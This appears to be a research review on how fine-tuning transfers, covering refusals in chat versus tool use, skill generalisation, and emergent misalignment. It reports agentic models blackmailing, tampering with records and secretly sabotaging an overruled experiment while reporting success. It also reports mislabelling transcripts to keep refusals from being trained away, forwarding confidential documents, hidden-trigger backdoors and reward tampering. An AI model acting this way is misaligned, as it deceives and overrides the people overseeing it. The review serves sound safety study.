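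The researchers then tested the models on gambles in four altered formats, one of which required the model to choose through a tool call. On the two Qwen models, the best version chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over the four formats. Models trained by SFT or DPO on the benchmark's own format did so 46–57% of the time. But on the two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. The Qwen figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance, since each is the best of twelve versions. The tool test still presented the gamble directly to the model, so it shows that a trained preference can persist when the model chooses through a tool call, but not that it would last through a long task.

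### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in refusals in 2024, according to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026). A browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people reworded the prompts, although it refused the same requests in chat. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misconduct persisted in agentic tasks after safety training on chat-style prompts.

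*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handled the same requests in plain chat and with tools available. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one that filled in a required approval with "skip_approval". Five open models refused 44–76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, they made unsafe calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat.

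Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so a low figure here isn't always a sign of caution. The wording differed slightly between the versions because the prompts with tools mentioned them explicitly. Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them sometimes refused in words while making forbidden tool calls. This happened 219 times even with safety reminders. But they scored the refusal on the model's final message, after it had finished calling tools, so a model that looked up patient records and then declined to pass them on would count. Such a model still failed, since it shouldn't have opened the records, but this is milder than refusing a transfer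 while making it.

None of this isolates the effect of SFT, because the models had gone through both SFT and RL on data that the researchers didn't control. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested the effect of SFT directly in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which included tool calls. They then gave the models 296 new harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page.

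After refusal training in plain text, three models made far fewer tool calls on harmful requests. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they hadn't simply stopped calling it. The results from the other four models were less useful because Llama-3.2-3B made fewer calls on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, two models stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens. With one recipe and one seed per model, it's hard to tell whether these failures come from the models or from a recipe that didn't suit them. The three successes refute the claim that such training cannot affect tool use, but many harmful calls remained, and the user stated each harmful request openly.

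A model that refuses openly harmful requests may still cause harm when it has to discover the problem itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on descriptions of good character, using SFT and then RL. These versions gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of dangerous requests disguised as mathematics problems, compared with 8.1% for the original model. But in an agentic test, two of them forwarded confidential documents to an outside address on a prompt where the original model declined. These are individual transcripts, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

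### Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4

Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail largely to the lack of tool use in its safety training. They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether training in other abilities had caused it as a side effect.

Part of their argument is that further RL made the models behave better, which would be odd if RL had caused the problem. This is good evidence against the idea that safety training accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, but weaker evidence against the idea that the behaviour was a side effect of training in other abilities, because the RL in that experiment used only environments aimed at harmlessness.

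In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage cancer research, misconduct was much more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it was still fairly common under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character, and that the model behaved worse when a story separated it from that character.

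The most direct test of the gap added tool definitions to safety training. The researchers started from an SFT version of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 and ran RL on several mixtures of safety environments. The simple environments had a harmful user request and little or no system prompt. The augmented ones kept the user's message but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the training still contained no autonomous work.

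Models trained with some augmented environments nevertheless improved faster on the agentic tests. The paper's introduction calls the reduction in misconduct substantial, while the detailed results call the improvement small but significant. The augmented environments added tools and new system prompts at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much the tool definitions contributed on their own.

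This training used RL rather than SFT, and the chat data that Kutasov and colleagues blame for the gap were also mostly for RL from human feedback. Their diagnosis therefore applies to SFT only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because neither method gives the model evidence about situations that its training prompts leave out. But RL also penalises bad answers that the model itself produces, so adding the same tool definitions might have a different effect in SFT.

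### How frontier agents behave in newer tests

Blackmail is no longer the most informative test for recent Claude models, which Anthropic has trained with such failures in mind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other failures in simulated deployments of models from six developers, then ran the main scenarios 20 times per model.

In one scenario, a founder closing his company asks an agent to tidy its files, including a line recording a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them, for instance by replacing the approved data with zeros and reporting a successful run. Of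 the other eleven models tested, many altered or blocked the work openly without permission, but only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run.

The researchers also asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 82.2% of single-exchange calls when told that the correct one, "non-compliant", would be used to train such refusals away. It mislabelled 7 runs out of 10 when given a similar labelling job at the end of a long audit it had conducted itself, and none when the instructions reversed the consequence. The two tasks used different transcripts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but here the model's behaviour in a single exchange was a fairly good guide to its behaviour as an agent.

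These figures can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make a given model fail. Some models also recognised the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in an evaluation. Only the labelling task has a chat version for comparison. The scenarios are evidence about how agents now behave, and only indirectly about whether chat training transferred.

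### Why good conduct in chat may not carry over

The lack of tool use in training is the most directly supported explanation, because adding tool definitions to Claude's RL environments helped. But training on similar examples isn't enough. Kutasov and colleagues ran SFT on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the agentic tests and in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, yet misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct much more, although those chats involved no tools.

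Training on examples with tools can even make a model's agentic behaviour worse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that SFT of Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use transcripts raised the rate at which the model leaked confidential information in an agentic test from 4.6% to about 24%. The rate rose by about as much when the researchers filtered harmful actions out of the data. What the examples teach about the assistant's reasons and character seems to matter at least as much as whether they contain tools.

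Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that a model fills such gaps with tendencies from pretraining, which draws on an idea called the persona selection model. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes the idea as follows: a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training elicits and refines some of them. A scenario about an AI facing shutdown resembles science fiction, so the model may continue it as science fiction would. The effect of the AI's name fits this account, as does the finding that training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct.

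Reversion mostly complements the missing-coverage explanation by describing how a model behaves where training data is lacking. The evidence from names is also ambiguous. If nearly all the safety data featured an assistant called Claude, another name is one more difference between the test and training, and that difference alone could make the model behave worse. Reversion also explains some failures poorly. A request to change a student's grade is not very dramatic, yet models that refuse it in chat may still make the tool call.

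Perhaps the model fails to foresee the consequences of its actions. The best evidence for this comes from robots. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models instructions such as "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air. Over five such tasks, the models refused 73% of requests in text and 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models later refused 18% of comparable trials on a real robot. No model that went ahead with the can in the real trials mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

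The models had the relevant knowledge, though. When a text prompt told them that they controlled a robot and listed the objects, they refused the task involving the can in 51 of 70 samples. When they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated robot, they never refused it. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia in 21 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of them. So the models often have the necessary foresight but fail to use it during the task. Each task had only one wording, and another model labelled the simulated trials, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect.

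Even a correct judgement may have little influence on what a model does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models either to judge whether a proposed tool call should be blocked or to choose the next call. The models sometimes judged that a call should be blocked and still preferred it. Information about safety could still be read from their hidden states while they were choosing. But shifting those states in the direction that pushed judgements towards "block" affected the choice only 1–4% as much as shifting them in a direction derived from the choices themselves. The study measured preferences among fixed options, not the behaviour of working agents, so the result may not fully hold over a long task.

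Better predictions are therefore not a complete remedy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied systems that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, and found that even reliable predictions made the agent safer only if it used them in its next decision. Poor foresight explains the blackmail cases least well. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model writes that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but concludes that its goal matters more.

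## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

Developers can't write example answers for every task users will bring, so they rely on SFT to also improve a model at tasks outside its training data. This is a transfer of skill rather than conduct, and early evidence for it was encouraging.

### Training on many tasks at once

In 2021, Google researchers built a model called FLAN, and an open collaboration called BigScience built another called T0. Both groups took dozens of existing language datasets, such as collections of summaries and reading-comprehension questions, and rewrote the examples as instructions with answers. Training on such examples became known as instruction tuning. To test for transfer, both groups left whole types of task out of training. For example, a model trained to summarise articles and answer questions might be tested on judging whether one sentence follows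 from another. Instruction tuning made both models much better at the types of task left out of training.

The variety of tasks probably mattered because it made the instruction informative. If every training example asks for a summary, a model can reach a low loss without using the instruction. If the same article sometimes comes with a request for a summary and sometimes with a question, the model has to use the instruction to determine which answer to give, and it needs the same skill for a new task.

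*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) cites FLAN as evidence that training on diverse instructions helps with unseen tasks. Its own experiments used one task at a time, and in them SFT seemed to hurt generalization.

In this debate, "generalisation" can refer to several kinds of change between training and testing, and a model can handle one kind but fail on the others. A test may change the instructions for a familiar task, for instance by changing what a playing card is worth. It may use harder versions of the same task, such as a puzzle with five cards instead of four. Or it may come from a new domain, such as chemistry after training on mathematics.

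### The claim that SFT memorises

Chu and colleagues used a card game, General Points, and a navigation task, V-IRL. In General Points, the model receives four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through the streets of a real city, one action at a time.

The prompt stated the rules of each task, and the researchers changed one rule after training. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test.

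All the models started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT. The researchers then trained them further with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The scores below are for the changed rules. Card scores are the share of puzzles solved, and navigation scores are the share of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
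|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changing the visual input but not the rules had a similar effect. SFT on black cards lowered the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL on black cards raised it to 41.2%.

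SFT therefore made the model worse under the new rules, removing an ability it already had. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too steep for poor navigation to be a likely cause. In a failed attempt that Chu and colleagues reproduce, the prompt allows only relative turns such as "left" and "slightly right", but the model, still using the vocabulary of its training, answers "northwest".

The RL results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On the card game with changed values, RL gained only three or four points. RL's gains also depended on letting the model try again after feedback from a program that checked its answers. The gain was 0.48 points with a single attempt and 5.99 with ten. SFT had used single correct answers. To see whether this explained the difference, the researchers also ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback, and performance under the new card rule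 still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from the data. But this experiment varied the attempts in the examples and not the rules, so the lack of variety in the rules could still explain the result.

### What a king is worth

Suppose the four cards are an ace, a three, a king and a six. Every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, so a correct answer is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24. Because the king's value never changes in training, a model could fit the examples by learning either that kings are always worth 10 or that they are worth whatever the prompt says.

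In the test, the prompt says that a king counts as 5, so a correct answer is 6 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 24. These numbers are small and familiar, so the item mainly tests whether the model follows the new instruction. If the model has learned that kings are always worth 10, it will write 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 again, which is wrong because no card is worth 10 now.

Under the rule in Chu and colleagues' test, the king counts as 13, so a correct answer is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. The model has to follow a new instruction and calculate with a number larger than any card value in its training, and it could fail for either reason.

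Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, separated the two. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves boxes onto targets by pushing but can't pull them. To detect models that had stopped using the instruction, they built a test in which the prompt stated a new rule but the grader applied the old one. A model that follows the new rule should fail this test, while a model that ignores it should do as well as in training.

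After SFT on bare answers, Llama solved 71% of ordinary card puzzles and 68% of the inconsistent ones, but none when face cards really counted as 5, so it was evidently still solving the old puzzle. In Sokoban, Llama and Qwen both scored at least 90% on the inconsistent test and 0% when the prompt gave the four moves new names. On the card game, however, Qwen scored 1% on the inconsistent test and 23% when face cards counted as 5, so the fixed instruction doesn't explain every failure.

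The researchers then varied the instruction during training. Some card examples counted face cards as 8 or 9, while others gave jacks, queens and kings different values. The prompt always stated which rule applied. They also tried examples with chain-of-thought reasoning, which is written out before the answer. Llama's success rates on the card game show that the two changes solved different problems.

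| Training | Face cards = 10, as in training | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules was enough when the new values were small. Under the rule from the original experiment, it hardly helped until the examples also contained reasoning. That rule combined a new instruction with harder arithmetic, and the arithmetic caused much of the difficulty.

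Training with reasoning alone was almost enough on the card game, presumably because a model that writes out its reasoning also writes down each card's value. It was less reliable in Sokoban. When letters replaced the names of the moves, Llama succeeded 32% of the time after training with reasoning alone, 89% after training on answers without reasoning but with varied names, and 95% after training with both reasoning and varied names.

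These results are good evidence that the collapse under new instructions isn't inherent to SFT, but weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that SFT can match RL. The SFT models were imitating reasoning examples from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RL on the same tasks. Llama's RL run on Sokoban also went badly, reaching only 43% on the training version of the puzzle. Lin and colleagues reported scores from the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

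### Harder versions of the same task

A model that follows instructions well may still have learned a method that works only on easy problems. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen on six-by-six Sokoban grids with one box. It solved 98% of new puzzles of that size, but only 64% on a ten-by-ten grid, 35% with a second box and 19% with both changes. The last figure fell to 9% when the names of the moves were varied, and rose to 40% with both varied names and written reasoning.

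Reasoning probably helps because a bare answer shows only the result of a search. The next move in Sokoban depends on a plan, and a model trained on moves alone can fit small puzzles by learning which positions go with which moves. Written reasoning contains the intermediate steps, which the model can repeat more times for a larger puzzle. The benefit is limited, since even the best SFT model solved fewer than a third of the five-card puzzles.

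Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, found an even sharper boundary between difficulty levels in a practical task, managing computer networks. Their benchmark generates sets of problems. In one set, the model has to plan changes to a data centre, such as adding a switch without breaking bandwidth limits. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 800 problems from the easiest of three levels, 600 from the middle level, 600 from the hardest, or 2,000 from all three.

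Each model trained on a single level did well at that level and much worse at the others. For example, the model trained on the middle level solved every test problem at that level but failed at the hardest. Only the model trained on a mix of levels scored above 0.96 at all three.

The mixed training covered every level in the test, so the high score shows that one model can learn all three levels but gives no evidence of transfer to a fourth. The mixed set was also about three times as large as the others. The experiment does show that a model can score perfectly at one level and fail at the next, even when a program generated both sets of problems in the same way.

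Some of what the models learned did carry over to harder problems. Even when the middle-level model got the hardest problems wrong, its changes often respected the constraints of the network, though that is easier than finding the right plan.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Studies of transfer between domains usually train on mathematics because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. For RL, they used the same problems and rewarded correct answers.

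Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the average score on mathematics from 27.7% to 49.8%, and reinforcement learning (RL) raised it to 53.8%. On four tests of reasoning in other subjects, SFT raised the average from 30.2% to 45.3%. The paper reports an average of 60.0% for RL on these tests, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation, SFT lowered the average from 45.7% to 21.1%, while RL raised it to 53.2%.

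SFT's average gain on other reasoning tasks came almost entirely from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. Scores on science questions rose by 13 points, while those on programming and medical questions fell. RL raised scores on all four.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models. To compare them, they divided a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics:

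$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means that the other tasks improved along with mathematics. Its size is less useful, because the gain on mathematics is in the denominator, so a small gain can make the index very large. One SFT model that improved by less than five points on mathematics got an index of +741.5 for other reasoning tasks.

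Counting only whether scores rose or fell, eight of the nine SFT models in the detailed comparison improved on other reasoning tasks, and all nine got worse on non-reasoning tasks. So SFT on reasoning data usually did transfer to other reasoning, and the main problem was damage elsewhere. All six RL models improved on other reasoning, and five also improved on non-reasoning tasks. But seven of the SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions, while the RL models started from base models, which had less of that ability to lose. The controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B is better evidence because it doesn't have this flaw.

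Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that experiments like this one stop too early. Huan and colleagues had trained for one and a half passes, or epochs, over their data. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems, again with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch they found a similar pattern, with much better mathematics, small gains in programming and science, and worse instruction-following. When they continued to eight epochs, scores outside mathematics often dipped early in training, then recovered and finished above the base model's.

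They also varied the training data. In the table below, AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA has graduate-level science questions and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
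| The same, with only the final summaries | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems, with short solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The second and third rows give the most informative comparison because their problems and final solutions are identical. Removing the exploratory reasoning eliminated most of the gain in programming and science. Training on the short human solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model worse in every column. Researchers who trained only on such solutions would conclude that SFT doesn't transfer.

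Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, is nearly the same game as General Points. Chu and colleagues had found that SFT on General Points didn't even transfer to the same game with a different value for the king. But SFT on Countdown, with long reasoning in the examples and a newer base model, improved performance in competition mathematics, programming and science. Ren and colleagues attribute this to general procedures in the reasoning, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end.

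Those procedures can only help a model that has the relevant knowledge. In InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, Countdown training barely changed the AIME score, from 1.7% to 2.3%. When the researchers trained Qwen3 models of different sizes on the full mathematics data, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and wrote long answers without reasoning any better. Training Qwen3-14B on programming problems alone brought its AIME score to 60.3%, almost as high as training on mathematics did. The programming examples can't have taught the model much competition mathematics. More likely, pretraining had already supplied that knowledge, and SFT taught the model to work at length before answering. This transfer is useful, but a developer shouldn't expect it to add knowledge the base model lacks.

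The dip and recovery probably explain only part of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual statements from invented ones, Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3%. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model for a single epoch on solutions from the same teacher, and their model scored 75.2%. The untrained base model also scored differently in the two papers, at 35.7% and 54.7%, so they must have run the test differently. A score near zero suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the expected form. Some of the apparent damage from SFT may therefore be due to the format of the model's answers.

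Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems and for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and RL is sensitive to the design of the reward. The same SFT on mathematics also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

### More examples or more repetition

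If training on one task for longer makes a model narrower, eight epochs should have reduced transfer. Longer training did reduce transfer in Lin and colleagues' models when they were trained on bare answers under a fixed rule. Accuracy under new instructions usually rose briefly, then fell to almost zero as training continued. The models mostly used the new move names and card values at first but soon stopped, except that Qwen still used the new card values part of the time. More examples wouldn't obviously have helped, because each would have contained the same instruction.

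Long reasoning is harder to learn, and repeating examples of it in training can increase transfer. Ren and colleagues compared eight epochs on 2,500 mathematics problems with one epoch on 20,000, keeping the number of updates and the batch size equal. Repetition gave better results on programming (51.7% against 45.4%) and science (59.9% against 46.8%), as well as on mathematics. More variety also helped, as eight epochs on all 20,000 problems raised the programming score to 55.1% and the science score to 63.3%, although this took eight times as much training as either of the other runs.

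Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) used much more repetition in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. With 51,200 updates in every run, Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on competition mathematics and science after one epoch on 51,200 examples, 38.8% after 32 epochs on 1,600, and 38.4% after 128 epochs on 400. By then the model could predict nearly every token of its training answers, which is normally a sign of harmful overfitting.

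Much of this improvement probably came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, since unfinished answers count as wrong. The models finished 24% of their answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32. The training set mixed mathematics, programming, instruction-following and conversation, so the main experiment repeats several kinds of task rather than a single one.

A second experiment trained only on mathematics, so it tests transfer to other tasks more directly. Olmo3-7B scored 3.0% on the science questions after one epoch of training on correct solutions, and 23.4% after 16 epochs on a correspondingly smaller set. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so this isn't evidence that the model became good at science. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked at least as well, reaching 29.3%. The model seems to have learned from repetition how to work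 through a problem and arrive at an answer, and this depended little on whether the answers in the training solutions were right.

Repeating the training data too many times can reduce performance, and the limit depends on the model. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128. Ren and colleagues found that performance fell broadly, including in mathematics, when they trained for 16 epochs at twice their usual learning rate without lowering it towards the end.

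Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training when the model predicts nearly all of the training tokens correctly. This may be a sensible rule for one dataset, but how closely a model fits its training data is a poor guide to choosing between datasets. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek data gave a much lower training loss but clearly worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Removing the solutions that branched most often into new approaches raised the average over five benchmarks by 3.6%.

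## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The skills that SFT teaches often stay close to the training task unless the examples are varied or include long reasoning, but changes in conduct can spread much further. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security holes, praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover.

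### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In Betley and colleagues' training data, a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under the usual rule, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also follows, an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context.

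Two control datasets help to explain the result. The first paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment, so training on code was not the cause. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it also behaved normally on the general questions. The effect of the insecure answers therefore depended on whether the request gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing them.

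A hidden trigger can confine the effect to messages that contain it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers to messages containing a special string and 6,000 secure answers to messages without it. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions only when the string was present, so a developer who didn't know the string would have found nothing wrong.

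Later studies produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. The examples don't have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues produced it with examples of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with popular ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers to the same questions also caused some.

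*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) had earlier reported a weaker effect of this kind in RL. Researchers at Anthropic rewarded models for increasingly serious ways of gaming their tasks. The models then tampered with their own reward, which they had not done in training, though in well under 1% of attempts.

### Ninety answers that fit one man

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case in a paper on what they call "weird generalization". The paper introduced the Hitler examples that Dubiński and colleagues later reused, a set of 90 questions with answers. In one, the assistant is asked for its favourite composer and names Wagner. Every question included the same instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones that GPT-4.1 itself had generated.

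A single answer, such as a liking for Wagner, isn't enough to identify a person, but very few people fit all 90 answers. When a prompt included the formatting instruction, the trained model often behaved as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Without the instruction, it identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. In Dubiński and colleagues' replication, models given the formatting instruction said their name was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

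To do this, the model had to combine many separate facts and then draw on pretraining for opinions that the 90 answers didn't contain. The effect therefore spread across very different kinds of behaviour, but it was limited to few contexts because it depended on a formatting instruction.

### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

The most common explanation is that these examples change the model's persona. A helpful assistant would rarely write insecure code without being asked, so the original model gives the training answers a low probability and the loss starts high. Training could lower the loss by making the assistant insert vulnerabilities when it writes code, without changing its other behaviour. It could also make the assistant a character who harms users, which would make insecure code more likely too. The training data contain only code, so they are consistent with both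 changes.

The broad change may be easier to learn. Pretraining has already given the model detailed representations of malicious characters, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen them. The narrow change also requires a way to tell code from everything else. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. The persona account also explains the result of the teaching control, since a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a security class.

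There is some evidence for this inside the models. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to break a model's hidden states down into thousands of features, then look for the texts that activate each one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified one feature in GPT-4o that was especially effective at making the original model misaligned when researchers activated it. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

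Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Activating individual features made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the features in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

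These interventions are good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but they don't establish that every narrow dataset works through the same mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately trained models and found three attention heads (parts of the attention layers) in the same locations across models, but activations from one model's heads only partly substituted for another's. Unpopular tastes in music also don't fit a villainous character well. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless represents those answers as malicious, which is possible but hard to check.

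Fine-tuning may cause misalignment partly by eroding earlier safety training, so that the model returns to how it behaved after pretraining. If this were the whole explanation, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. Zhang and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.3 between the two models' scores on individual questions, and the scores usually differed significantly on the larger question sets. Reversion therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained.

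### How the behaviour reaches other prompts

A persona could explain what the model learns, but not how training on programming requests affects its answer to someone who is bored. The *piggyback hypothesis*, which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues proposed in June 2026, attributes this transfer to the special tokens of the chat template. Training can lower the loss on every example by tying the behaviour to the hidden states at these tokens. The same tokens appear in every other chat, so the behaviour carries over to those chats.

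The experiments with persona prompts are consistent with this hypothesis, since patching the marker that opens the assistant's turn removed part of a widely spread reward-hacking habit. The hypothesis is compatible with the persona account, because the tokens might carry a persona. But it suggests a different remedy, which is to keep the behaviour from attaching to tokens that all conversations share.

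Similarity between the questions also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the hidden states on training and test prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike when the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before training, as we would expect from Ren and Sutherland's formula.

Only some of the words in the training answers may be responsible. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, examined a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. For each token $y_i$ in the training answers, they calculated how much the training had raised its log probability:

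$$s_i = \log \pi_{\theta_0 + \Delta\theta}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change from training. The top 5% of tokens made up 32% of the total increase. In the Llama model, few of these tokens were medical terms, and many were words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", which make bad advice sound certain.

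Masud and Parvez then trained new models on the same text but excluded the 40% of tokens with the highest scores from the loss. In a small Llama model, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, compared with 8.0% when a random 40% was excluded. In a small Qwen model, it fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, compared with 6.4% when a random 40% was excluded.

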